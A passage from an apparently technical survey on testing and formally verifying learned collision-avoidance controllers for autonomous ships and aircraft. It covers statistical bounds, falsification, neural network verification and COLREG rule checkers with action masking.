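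The bound assumes that the designer chose the controller before seeing the results. Suppose a team tests nine controllers on 100 voyages each, and each has a true collision rate of 3 percent. Each controller has about a 5 percent chance of having no collisions, but the chance that at least one of the nine has none is about 35 percent. If the team publishes only the best result, the 3 percent bound is no longer justified. The remedy is to test the chosen controller again on new voyages.

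Pham and colleagues checked for a similar problem, because they had originally used the test data to help choose both the saved versions of their networks and PAR's settings. They chose the networks again using only October's traffic, kept the same PAR settings, and tested them on traffic from November and December. The collision rates were 1.2 to 3.3 percent, almost the same as before.

### Which voyages the bound covers

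Like any probability bound, this one holds only for voyages similar to those in the test. It does not cover a different port, or the same port if the other ships behave differently.

Pham and colleagues tested a PPO policy that was not constrained to resemble human behaviour, using a test set of 6,538 recorded passages from the western traffic lanes of the Singapore Strait. When the policy controlled one ship and the others repeated their recorded tracks, it collided in 4.9 percent of episodes, compared with 7.5 percent for the imitation network. When a copy of the policy controlled every qualifying ship, the collision rate rose to 56 percent.

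The network and the stretch of water were the same. A plausible reason for the difference is that the policy had learned an unusual route. Its tracking error, measured against the recorded tracks, was about twelve times that of the imitation network. Such a route may well be empty when one ship takes it, but not when all the others do too. A company could make the same mistake by testing one autonomous ship among conventional ones and then converting the whole fleet.

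Water currents can also change the collision rate. Pham and colleagues took imitation networks trained without a current and tested them in a realistic one. The collision rate rose from 20 to 31 percent in AEW and from 45 to 55 percent in AESPA. Training new networks with the current hardly helped, although these networks could not observe the current directly. The same current barely changed the collision rate under a different model of ship motion, in which the bow always points along the ship's course through the water. Each comparison used only one trained network, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. But a designer who doesn't know which model is closer to the real ship cannot tell from these tests whether the current is dangerous.

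Widening the tests to cover more conditions helps, but the designer then has to decide how often each condition should appear. As with the ferry in fog, the overall rate can also hide a high risk in rare conditions. To get a bound for storms, the designer has to apply the 3/N rule to the stormy voyages alone, so 30,000 tests that include 300 storms give a bound of about 1 percent for storms.

### Why repeating a scenario adds little

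Simulated tests involve two kinds of chance. One determines the situation, such as where the ships are and how they move. The other comes from the controller, if it picks its actions partly at random. A "random seed" is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and changing it may affect both the situation and the controller's actions, or only the actions.

Suppose a controller always collides in one traffic situation out of 100 and never in the rest. A tester draws 100 situations at random and runs each one 300 times, with a new seed for the controller each time. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 situations is dangerous, in which case all 30,000 runs end without a collision. If the tester then applied the 3/N rule with N = 30,000, they would estimate a collision rate below one in 10,000, when the true rate is one in 100. N should be 100, because changing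 the seed never changes whether this controller collides in a given situation.

Pham and colleagues trained three versions of each network from different seeds and ran all of them on the same episodes, so the 22,800 runs for AEW cover only 7,600 situations. They point out that the spread between the three versions measures how much training varies, not uncertainty about other traffic.

Even those 7,600 episodes are probably not fully independent. They come from 92 days of traffic, or about 83 episodes a day, and a ship can stay at anchor while many others pass, so one badly placed tanker could cause several collisions. In the extreme case, where all the episodes of a day succeed or fail together, a perfect score would count as 92 independent tests, and the bound would be 3.2 percent instead of 0.04 percent. The correct bound is presumably between the two, and a tester could estimate it by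 comparing results within and between days.

Testing several seeds is still useful, because training the same way twice can produce very different networks. The three PPO policies for AEW that had no tie to human behaviour reached the goal in 88, 12 and 1 percent of episodes. A test result therefore applies only to the network that was tested. If the operator retrains it, even with the same data and settings, they have to start testing again.

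### Searching for failures

Random testing is slow to find rare failures because most voyages are uneventful. Falsification searches for failures by adjusting a scenario step by step until the controller breaks a rule. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses falsification during training, with two ships on the open sea. The agent controls the give-way vessel, and the search controls the other ship.

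The search needs a precise rule, which the researchers write in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. The rule is roughly that whenever an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the agent must turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be off its collision course within 150 seconds. Two ships are on a collision course if keeping their present courses and speeds would make their protected zones, each with a radius of 900 metres, touch within seven minutes.

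The researchers turn each condition into a margin, which is positive if the ship meets the condition and negative if it does not. A verdict of "obeyed" or "broken" would not guide the search, because it would not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. They divide each margin by the ship's maximum speed, turning rate or acceleration, so that all the margins are in seconds and can be compared. The simulated ship can turn by at most about 0.86 degrees per second. If it has not turned at all, it is 20 degrees short of the required turn, and its score for turning is −23. If it has turned by 29 degrees, the score is about +10.

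The logic then combines these margins into one number:

- For "A and B", the score is the lower of the two.
- For "A or B", it is the higher of the two.
- For "at some time in this period", it is the highest score in the period.
- For "at all times", it is the lowest.

Suppose the agent turns by 29 degrees in time, which scores +10, but never quite leaves its collision course, and its best score on that condition is −5. It has to meet both conditions, so its overall score is the lower of the two, −5. A negative score means the agent broke the rule, and a more negative score means a worse violation.

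An agent also obeys the rule if no encounter ever happens, so a search that used only the total could spend its time on ships that are nowhere near each other. The researchers therefore compute two scores. The search first lowers the one that measures how far the scenario is from becoming an encounter. Once there is an encounter, it lowers the other, which measures how well the agent responds.

Each search begins with random starting positions. The program proposes a sequence of accelerations and turns for the other ship, simulates up to 20 minutes against the current agent, and calculates the score. It then tries variations on the sequences with the lowest scores. The researchers compared three standard methods for choosing the variations: an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, particle swarm optimization and simulated annealing. The search ends when the agent breaks the rule or after 320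 simulations. The other ship must obey its own traffic rules throughout, so that the agent's violation cannot be blamed on it.

In each round of training, the program adds 16 of these scenarios to a pool of 1,024 and discards the oldest. PPO then trains the agent on scenarios drawn at random from the pool. As the agent improves, the search has to find new weaknesses, so the pool keeps changing.

The researchers trained ten agents with each search method and ten with random scenarios. They tested the agents on 10,000 random scenarios and another 10,000 from the pools the searches built. The ranges in the table cover the three search methods.

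| Measure | Ordinary training | With falsification |
|---|---|---|
| **Random scenarios** | | |
| An encounter triggered the rule | 21% | 33–38% |
| Agent obeyed the rule when it applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| No violation, counting all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Agent reached its goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| **Scenarios from the searches** | | |
| An encounter triggered the rule | 66% | 47–50% |
| Agent obeyed the rule when it applied | 36% | 72–73% |
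| No violation, counting all scenarios | 58% | 87% |

The searches were very good at finding weaknesses. The ordinary agent obeyed the rule in 78 percent of random encounters but in only 36 percent of those the searches found. It scored 95.7 percent over all random scenarios mainly because nearly four-fifths of them contained no encounter to test it. A collision rate can mislead in the same way if most test voyages take place in empty water.

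Agents trained with falsification also broke the rules less often, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In random encounters, the share of violations fell by about half. Across all random scenarios, violations fell only from 4.3 to about 3.5 percent, because the new agents got into more encounters. The much larger improvement on the searched scenarios is harder to interpret, because those scenarios came from the falsification agents' training pools. These agents had therefore trained on similar scenarios, and in some cases probably on the same ones.

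However, the share of voyages completed on random scenarios fell from 75 percent to about 45 percent. The falsification agents made wider avoiding manoeuvres, and an episode lasted at most 20 minutes. The researchers had also tuned PPO's settings for ordinary training and reused them unchanged, so better settings might recover some of the loss. The study reports how well the agents obeyed the traffic rule, but not how many ships collided.

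Finding a failure proves that the controller can fail and gives the designer an example to study, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the controller is safe. The other ship's movements over 80 time steps consist of 160 numbers, two per step. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be more than 10^48 possible sequences, and the search tries at most 320 from each starting position. The search uses the score to guide it towards failures. If a controller fails only in a small region of scenarios and does well in those around it, the score may not lead the search there.

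An unsuccessful search does not justify the 3/N bound either, because the bound requires voyages drawn at random from the traffic that the ship will meet. The search picks its scenarios deliberately, so 30,000 unsuccessful attempts do not show that the collision rate is below one in 10,000. They may be more convincing than 30,000 random voyages, especially if the same search quickly finds faults in other controllers, but converting them into a probability requires further assumptions. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* accordingly does not claim that its agents will always obey the rule. It recommends combining the learned policy with a separate safeguard to ensure that they do.

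## Can a trained network be proved safe on its own?

Once training ends, the weights stop changing and the network is a mathematical function. Researchers can then use neural network verification to prove statements about all of its inputs at once, including those that no test voyage produced. The designer specifies a range for each input and a range of acceptable outputs. A program then proves that every combination of inputs within the input ranges leads to an acceptable output, finds one that doesn't, or runs out of time.

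### A network with two neurons

Imagine a boat that slows down when an obstacle is ahead. Its only input, x, is the direction of the obstacle in tens of degrees, so −1 means 10 degrees to port and 1 means 10 degrees to starboard. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs a speed in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

speed = h₁ + h₂

Neurons called ReLUs pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The designer wants a proof that the boat never exceeds 1.5 metres per second while the obstacle is within 10 degrees of the bow.

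The simplest method works forwards through the network, calculating the lowest and highest value each neuron can have. If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron is between 0 and 1, so the speed is between 0 and 2 metres per second. These interval bounds are too loose for the proof, even though the boat never goes faster than 1 metre per second. They are loose because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, but h₁ reaches 1 only when the obstacle is to starboard and h₂ only when it is to port.

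Splitting the range at zero solves the problem:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The speed stays below 1.5 in both halves, which together cover the whole range, so the proof is complete.

In a larger network, the overestimates grow from layer to layer and the program has to split more often. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A good program skips most of these cases because the bounds often show that a neuron is always on or always off in the range the program is examining.

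### Proofs about single decisions

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or reports that there is no conflict. Verification examines only the finished network, so it doesn't matter that these networks learned from a table rather than by RL.

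In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Two of the properties state that a network never reports "no conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, taking about 11 hours in total. For another property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and for one more it reached no answer within the time limit.

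Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided the behaviour was acceptable. Verification checks only the properties the designer wrote down, which may not quite match what the designer wanted.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. Even if the network is proved to recommend a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left, the turn could still end in a collision, or the network could reverse it a few seconds later.

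### Proofs about a whole encounter

To prove that no collision can occur, the program has to analyse the network and the aircraft together over many decisions. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* for networks inspired by the same family of systems. They bounded the networks' outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop if both aircraft stayed within set limits on their motion. They proved some networks safe, but found that looser limits could make encounters unsafe.

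In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe on their own under very favourable assumptions. They assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the controlled aircraft follows every recommendation immediately. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

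The researchers first added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run it on each one. The program starts from every possible collision and works backwards. It calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, keeps the cases in which the network would have given the command that led to the collision, and repeats. If the search reaches a point where the two aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, the distance at which the system switches on, the program has found an encounter that ends in a collision.

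It usually found one in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one encounter, the controlled aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster aircraft behind it when the network turned it back into the faster aircraft's path.

Bak and Tran proved that a controlled aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second is safe, but only for the version of the system with rounding. The proof took 32 minutes. In the original system, they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

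They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes and converge. The average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had no collisions.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that follows an encounter step by step covers only as many steps as the program calculates. To cover any length of time, researchers look for a set of safe situations that the controller never leaves. One way to describe such a set is a barrier certificate, a function B that satisfies three conditions:

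- B is zero or negative in every situation where a voyage can start.
- B is positive in every collision.
- Whenever B is zero or negative, the controller's next action keeps it zero or negative.

If all three hold, B can never become positive, so a collision can never happen.

The container ship that Krasowski and Althoff simulated, which can slow down by 0.048 metres per second every second, provides a simple example. Suppose it is heading for a stationary obstacle d metres ahead at speed v. A suitable function is

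B = v²/(2 × 0.048) + 100 − d

B is the stopping distance plus a margin of 100 metres, minus the distance available. At 8 metres per second and 1,000 metres from the obstacle, B is about −233. The verification program then only has to check one decision at a time, testing whether the network brakes hard enough to keep B at or below zero in every situation where it is already zero or negative.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies similar reasoning to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Earlier researchers had proved that a set of permitted manoeuvres avoids collisions indefinitely, so Teuber and colleagues only had to check whether the networks always choose one of them. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advice that there is no conflict.

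Of the eight networks, one for each previous recommendation, two passed and six failed. In one failure, the network's recommendation to descend leads a climbing pilot into a near collision six seconds later. Even the two that passed could fail when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input range.

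Few control problems come with a ready-made set of safe manoeuvres or a formula as simple as the one for braking, so researchers often train a second network to serve as B. A verification program then checks whether this network meets the conditions. If it does, the proof is as good as one that uses a hand-written formula.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Single-decision proofs have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tools on the 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also came first among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP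 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 runner-up was a new tool that two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The tools can also handle far larger networks. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. But these properties cover only limited changes to particular images, a tiny part of the classifier's possible inputs. A safety proof for a controller has to cover every situation the controller might get into.

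Work on learned barrier certificates still deals with small systems. The competition included 12 questions about them, for systems described by two to six numbers. Three tools answered all 12, and half of the certificates turned out to be invalid. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for learning a certificate and a controller together require full knowledge of the system and rely on solvers that work poorly with deep networks. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends learned certificates to systems with random disturbances, but its examples include a pendulum that the controller has to swing upright, a much simpler problem than navigating a busy strait.

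The verification tools can themselves contain errors. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. They eventually want to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

### Would this work for a ship?

Little work of this kind seems to exist for ships or boats. In one example, *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021), Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli trained policies for a small water-monitoring boat in simulated waves. The network has two layers of 64 neurons with a memory layer between them. Its 17 inputs are 15 laser distance readings plus the target's direction and distance.

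Marchesini and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee the boat's safety in every situation. They checked three rules of sensible behaviour instead, such as going straight or turning right when an obstacle is close on the left. For each rule, their program divided the relevant inputs into small ranges and calculated the share in which the network could break it.

The policies came from the best training runs of two methods that reached their targets in over 95 percent of attempts. With one method, the policies from one run broke the rule about obstacles on the left in an average of 9.3 percent of the input range, while those from another run never broke it. With obstacles on both sides, where the boat should go straight, the averages were between 3.1 and 7.1 percent. These figures don't show how often the boat would make a mistake on the water, because some combinations of readings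 are much more common than others. Like the properties in *Reluplex*, the rules cover only single decisions.

Network size is probably not the main obstacle. The policy that Meyer and colleagues trained in 2019 has 128 hidden neurons, less than half as many as an ACAS Xu network.

The number of inputs is a bigger problem. Meyer and colleagues' policy has about 30, mostly distances to obstacles. If a program divided each input range into ten parts, the number of combinations would grow from 100,000 for five inputs to 10^30 for 30. Many of these combinations could never occur, because all the readings come from the same few obstacles, but someone would have to specify which ones in the program.

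Describing the scene instead of the sensor readings may solve part of the problem. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The researchers put an image generator in front of it, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. A designer could do the same for a ship with a model of its sensors, although the proof would then depend on that model. Each additional ship would still add about four inputs for its position, course and speed.

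Checking the sensors together with the network would also catch faults that checking the network alone would miss, such as the blind spot for small islands in Larsen and colleagues' software.

Errors can also compound over a long chain of decisions. A ship that chooses an action every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions in an hour. If the calculation overestimated the range of possible positions by 1 percent at each step, the range would be about 36 times too wide after an hour. A barrier certificate avoids this build-up, but somebody has to find one that works for a slow, underactuated ship near other traffic.

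The hardest part is the behaviour of other ships. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) presents a way to verify that several learned agents avoid each other even with measurement errors. The method requires knowing how each agent moves and what policy it follows, and nobody has such a policy for a human crew. The designer can assume that other ships hold their course, which is often false, or allow them any movement within physical limits, which may make a proof impossible. Bak and Tran point out that a faster aircraft that deliberately pursues a slower one can defeat any avoidance system of this kind.

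A proof looks feasible with the tools of 2026 if there is only one other ship, it holds its course and speed, the sensors are exact and the network is small. The network would still have to pass the safety check. Teuber and colleagues wanted to try their method on more systems, but were limited mainly by a shortage of safe networks. A designer whose network fails can retrain it on the counterexamples, but the next version may also fail.

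## Can a rule checker keep the agent from choosing an unsafe action?

A designer can restrict the agent's actions instead of proving that the network itself is safe. Krasowski and Althoff wrote a program that identifies which actions obey the COLREGs, and their agent can choose only among those. The agent therefore obeys the rules from the first training episode, when its weights are still random. However, the proof covers only compliance with the rules, not collision avoidance.

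### Turning the COLREGs into formulas

The checker needs a version of the COLREGs without words such as "early" and "substantial". Krasowski and Althoff wrote one in temporal logic, where G means "at all times" and F means "at some time in this period". With their numbers filled in, the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is

G( lasting crossing ⇒ F[0 s, 130 s](avoiding turn) and F[60 s, 200 s](no collision course) )

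Whenever a crossing begins and is going to last, the ship must make a proper avoiding turn within 130 seconds and be off its collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the crossing begins. These limits allow 60 seconds to judge the situation and 70 seconds for each of the manoeuvre's two stages.

Each term in the formula has its own definition:

- **Collision course.** If both ships held their course and speed, they would pass within about two lengths of the other ship in the next seven minutes.
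- **Crossing.** The ships are on a collision course, and the other one is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard and heading towards the left.
- **Lasting.** The crossing would continue for 60 seconds if neither ship did anything.
- **Avoiding turn.** The ship turns to starboard by at least 20 degrees.

Only the 112.5-degree boundary comes from the COLREGs. Krasowski and Althoff chose the other figures, so their proof applies to their interpretation of the rules, which a court or a ship's officer might not share.

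The rules for head-on encounters and overtaking have the same form. A fourth rule forbids a stand-on ship from turning during the encounter. The fifth rule requires an emergency manoeuvre if the other ship could soon hit the agent's ship, and the manoeuvre must continue until the danger is over. This emergency rule takes priority over the others, and the stand-on rule has the lowest priority.

A statechart, a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them, determines which rule applies. Three of its six modes are for giving way.

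| Mode | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | Any ordinary action |
| Give way: head-on, crossing or overtaking | A turn that begins a verified avoiding manoeuvre |
| Stand on | Only to hold course and speed |
| Emergency | Only the emergency controller |

Krasowski and Althoff prove that at most one of the four encounter types can apply to a pair of ships at any moment. For example, the other ship cannot be in the front sector and the right-hand sector at once. With a third ship, two types could apply together and require incompatible actions.

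The checker allows the learned policy more than one action only in the first two rows of the table. In the other two rows it allows just one, so training does not affect what the ship does.

### Where could the other ship be in three minutes?

For the ordinary rules, the checker assumes that the other ship will hold its course and speed. To detect an emergency, it instead calculates the other ship's reachable set, which contains every position the ship could occupy under stated limits on its motion. Krasowski and Althoff assume that the other ship can accelerate by at most 0.045 metres per second every second, in any direction, and never exceeds 10 metres per second.

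A constant acceleration a moves a ship ½at² away from where it would otherwise have been after time t. Over the 180 seconds that the checker looks ahead, this comes to

½ × 0.045 × 180² = 729 metres

The other ship may therefore be up to 729 metres from its constant-velocity position. The speed limit reduces how far ahead of that position it can get. At a constant 7 metres per second, a ship would cover 1,260 metres in three minutes. If it accelerates straight ahead, it reaches the limit of 10 metres per second after 67 seconds, so it ends up only about 440 metres further on. It can still fall behind by the full 729 metres, or move almost that far to the side. The checker then enlarges the region of possible positions by the size of the hull.

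An emergency begins if the controlled ship, holding its course and speed, would touch the other ship's region at any moment in those three minutes. This can happen even when the ships are not on course to collide. Suppose they are due to pass 500 metres apart in three minutes. The other ship could close that gap by turning, so the checker switches to emergency mode.

The region's radius grows with the square of the time. Before the speed limit is applied, it is 81 metres after one minute, 729 metres after three and almost 4 kilometres after seven. The test encounters begin with each ship 2 to 3.5 kilometres from the point of closest approach. If the checker used reachable sets for the full seven minutes of its collision-course test, nearly every encounter would count as an emergency from the start.

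Krasowski and Althoff note that the limits used to compute a reachable set must cover everything real vessels can do, and the assumed acceleration limit of 0.045 metres per second squared looks too low for that. A turning vessel also accelerates sideways, at a rate equal to its speed times its turning rate. In ordinary operation, their own controlled ship may turn at 0.018 radians per second, or about one degree per second. At a speed of 7 metres per second, this produces a sideways acceleration of 0.126 metres per second squared, nearly three times the assumed limit.

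After 40 seconds of such a turn, a ship would be 99 metres from its constant-velocity position, but the calculation allows for only 36 metres. A slow-turning tanker may well stay within that limit, but a ship as agile as the controlled one could leave its reachable set, and the checker might then detect an emergency too late. The constructed tests would not reveal this problem, because the other ships in them sail almost straight.

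### Finding a manoeuvre that obeys the rules

In ordinary operation, each of the agent's actions combines one of seven accelerations with one of seven turning rates. When the ship has to give way, the checker searches for collision-avoidance manoeuvres made of 40-second segments.

1. It begins with turns in the required direction that change the heading by at least 20 degrees in 40 seconds. Only the two fastest turning rates do this, with turns of about 28 and 41 degrees.
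2. It simulates each turn, assuming that the other ship holds its course and speed. A turn passes if the ship stays clear of a safety zone around the other hull and is off its collision course at the end.
3. If a turn fails, the checker adds a second segment, in which the ship either keeps turning or goes straight at the same or a higher speed.
4. It continues adding segments until at least one version passes or the manoeuvre reaches 200 seconds.

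The agent can then choose among the turns that begin a successful manoeuvre. If the encounter is not over at the end of a segment, the agent can choose only among the continuations that passed.

Action masking enforces this restriction. The network gives every action a probability, and the mask sets the forbidden ones to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s,a) · π(a|s) / Σ_b φ(s,b) · π(b|s)

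Here π(a|s) is the probability the network assigns to action a in situation s. The value φ is 1 if the checker has verified the action and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all actions b.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes it from two methods that change an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, which may be random or come from a backup controller. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

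Suppose the network gives a probability of 60 percent to holding course, 30 percent to the 28-degree turn and 10 percent to the 41-degree turn, and only the turns are safe. The methods then lead to different behaviour:

| Method | Hold course | 28-degree turn | 41-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Masking | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Random replacement | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Projection | 0% | 90% | 10% |

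Masking, projection and random replacement all exclude the unsafe action, but they differ in what the agent practises during training. Masking preserves the network's relative preferences among the safe actions. Projection concentrates practice on actions at the edge of what is safe, while random replacement spreads it across the safe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All of them kept the systems safe, and replacement performed best on average across five RL algorithms. Masking is therefore not always the best choice, but it is practical for this ship because there are few enough actions for the checker to examine one by one.

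### The emergency controller

In an emergency, a hand-written controller takes over. It may change the ship's speed by up to 0.24 metres per second every second, five times the ordinary limit, and turn faster than usual. It has three responses:

- If the other ship is coming from almost directly behind and a short burst of speed would take the controlled ship out of its reach, the controller accelerates.
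- If the other ship is ahead and coming roughly towards the controlled ship, the controller turns by 90 degrees. If the emergency continues, it then steers behind the other ship.
- In all other cases, it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern straight away.

The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than 350 metres off. Krasowski and Althoff did not verify that the emergency manoeuvres minimise the risk of collision. They explain that the COLREGs do not define what minimising risk means, so there was no specification to check the controller against.

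### Results with and without the checker

Critical encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them, using 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. They also extracted 49 critical encounters from a month of AIS data for three areas off the US coast, and replaced one of the real ships in each with the controlled ship.

Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of agent with PPO. The baseline agent received a penalty for collisions but no information about the COLREGs. The second agent's reward also included a term for following the COLREGs. The third had the same reward as the second, and the checker masked its actions throughout training. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind from different random seeds, for three million time steps each. They then tested the first two kinds with and without the checker.

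| Agent | Constructed: reached goal | Constructed: collided | Recorded: reached goal | Recorded: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 83.1% | 0.41% |
| Rules in the reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Masked during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Baseline, checker added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Rules in the reward, checker added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |

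Putting the rules in the reward hardly reduced collisions. On the constructed encounters, agents trained this way broke the rules 2.24 times per voyage on average, compared with 2.65 for the baseline. The masked agents never broke the rules. They also had no collisions during training, while about 5 percent of the other agents' training voyages ended in a collision.

Masking modestly reduced performance. On the constructed encounters, the masked agents reached the goal about as often as the baseline agents but 4.4 percentage points less often than the agents with the rules in their reward. Their voyages lasted 647 seconds on average, compared with 544.

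Adding the checker only after training prevented collisions on these encounters but hurt performance much more. The share of voyages that reached the goal fell by more than 40 percentage points. Krasowski and Althoff think the likely cause is distribution shift, meaning that the agents ended up in situations unlike those they had trained on.

An agent that trained without the checker could take any route. Once the checker is on, the ship may have to turn well away from its goal and stay on that course until the encounter is over. The agent then regains control at a position and heading that it seldom or never met in training, whereas the masked agents had practised such recoveries thousands of times. The goal area is only 400 metres by 60 metres, so an agent that steers poorly from there can easily miss it.

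Emergencies probably made this worse. Agents that trained with the checker received a small penalty whenever the emergency controller took over, so they had a reason to avoid emergencies. In the constructed encounters, the controller was active for 6 percent of their time steps, compared with about 10 percent when Krasowski and Althoff added the checker only after training.

On the recorded encounters, adding the checker late lowered the goal-reaching rate by only 4.8 percentage points for the baseline agents and 2.3 points for the agents with rules in their reward. These encounters were less critical, and the emergency controller was in control only 2 to 3 percent of the time, so the agents spent more of each voyage in familiar situations. With the checker on, the masked agents' goal-reaching rate did not differ statistically significantly from that of either other kind of agent.

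The constructed encounters show that training with the checker can make a large difference when the checker has to intervene often. A designer who tested only on recorded traffic might conclude that it makes little difference.

The recorded encounters are also weak evidence about collisions. Ten agents each sailed 49 encounters, for a total of 490 voyages, so the 0.41 percent collision rate without the checker means two collisions, which the checker reduced to none.

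### What is proved and what is only observed

Krasowski and Althoff first prove that the statechart correctly represents their formal rules and the priorities among them. They then prove, for each mode, that every action the checker permits obeys the rule in force. An agent that can choose only permitted actions must therefore obey the formal rules, whatever its network has learned.

Such a proof is useful because IMO's 2026 safety code requires autonomous ships to comply with the COLREGs (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*). But the proof does not show that the ship never collides, mainly because of the emergency rule. A ship obeys that rule by running the emergency controller until the danger is over, even if the controller steers it into the other ship.

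The absence of collisions is therefore a test result, so the 3/N rule applies. If the encounters are independent, 600 constructed encounters without a collision give a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.5 percent on the collision rate of any one masked agent. The 49 recorded encounters give a bound of about 6 percent. The agents without the checker collided in about 3 percent of the same constructed encounters, so the 0.5 percent bound is good evidence that the checker helps.

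The rule-following part also has a gap. Krasowski and colleagues give the general argument for why a checked agent stays safe. The system starts in a situation with at least one verified action, and every verified action leads only to situations that also have one, so the agent always has a verified action to take.

Nobody has proved the second part of that argument for the ship. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the thresholds by hand so that the ship would notice encounters early enough to respond, and they left to future work a proof that the ship can always satisfy the rules. If the other ship turns suddenly, the search may find no manoeuvre that passes, or an emergency may interrupt a manoeuvre that had passed. The ship then depends on the unverified emergency controller.

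Krasowski and Althoff call their goal legal safety, meaning that a vehicle avoids causing collisions by obeying the traffic rules. Krasowski and colleagues describe this as a common way to weaken a safety specification, since it permits collisions that other traffic makes inevitable. The standard is sensible for deciding who is to blame, but passengers need the collision not to happen.

### Can later methods relax the assumptions?

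The proof depends on the assumptions from the first section: two power-driven ships, open sea, exact measurements and a perfect model of the controlled ship's motion. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 relax one or two of these assumptions, but each involves a trade-off.

In *Staying on Spec* (2026), Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues address waves and imperfect models of ship motion, and criticise the earlier method for relying on simplified models. Their own method builds on *pacSTL* (2025), a temporal logic for reachable sets that contain the true motion with a stated probability.

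The researchers first ran about 100 trials with model ships in a laboratory pool and recorded how far the motion departed from their equations. They put the largest departures into a simulator, fitted reachable sets to 1,500 simulated movements, and checked the sets against 1,500 new ones. This gives a probability bound instead of a hard limit. With very high confidence, at most 2.6 to 4.5 percent of movements leave the set during a 2.5-second forecast, depending on the ship's speed and the waves.

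The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same. In 2 of 60 later trials with waves, the disturbances fell outside the range Dietrich and colleagues had assumed.

They then used the sets to decide when a 1-metre model tugboat should turn away from a 2.6-metre drillship. The tugboat turned as soon as any position in the drillship's reachable set would count as an encounter. It had no collisions in 40 encounters, half of them in waves. With a monitor that predicted a single path for the drillship, it had five collisions in 40 encounters. With a common measure based on the time to closest approach, it had one.

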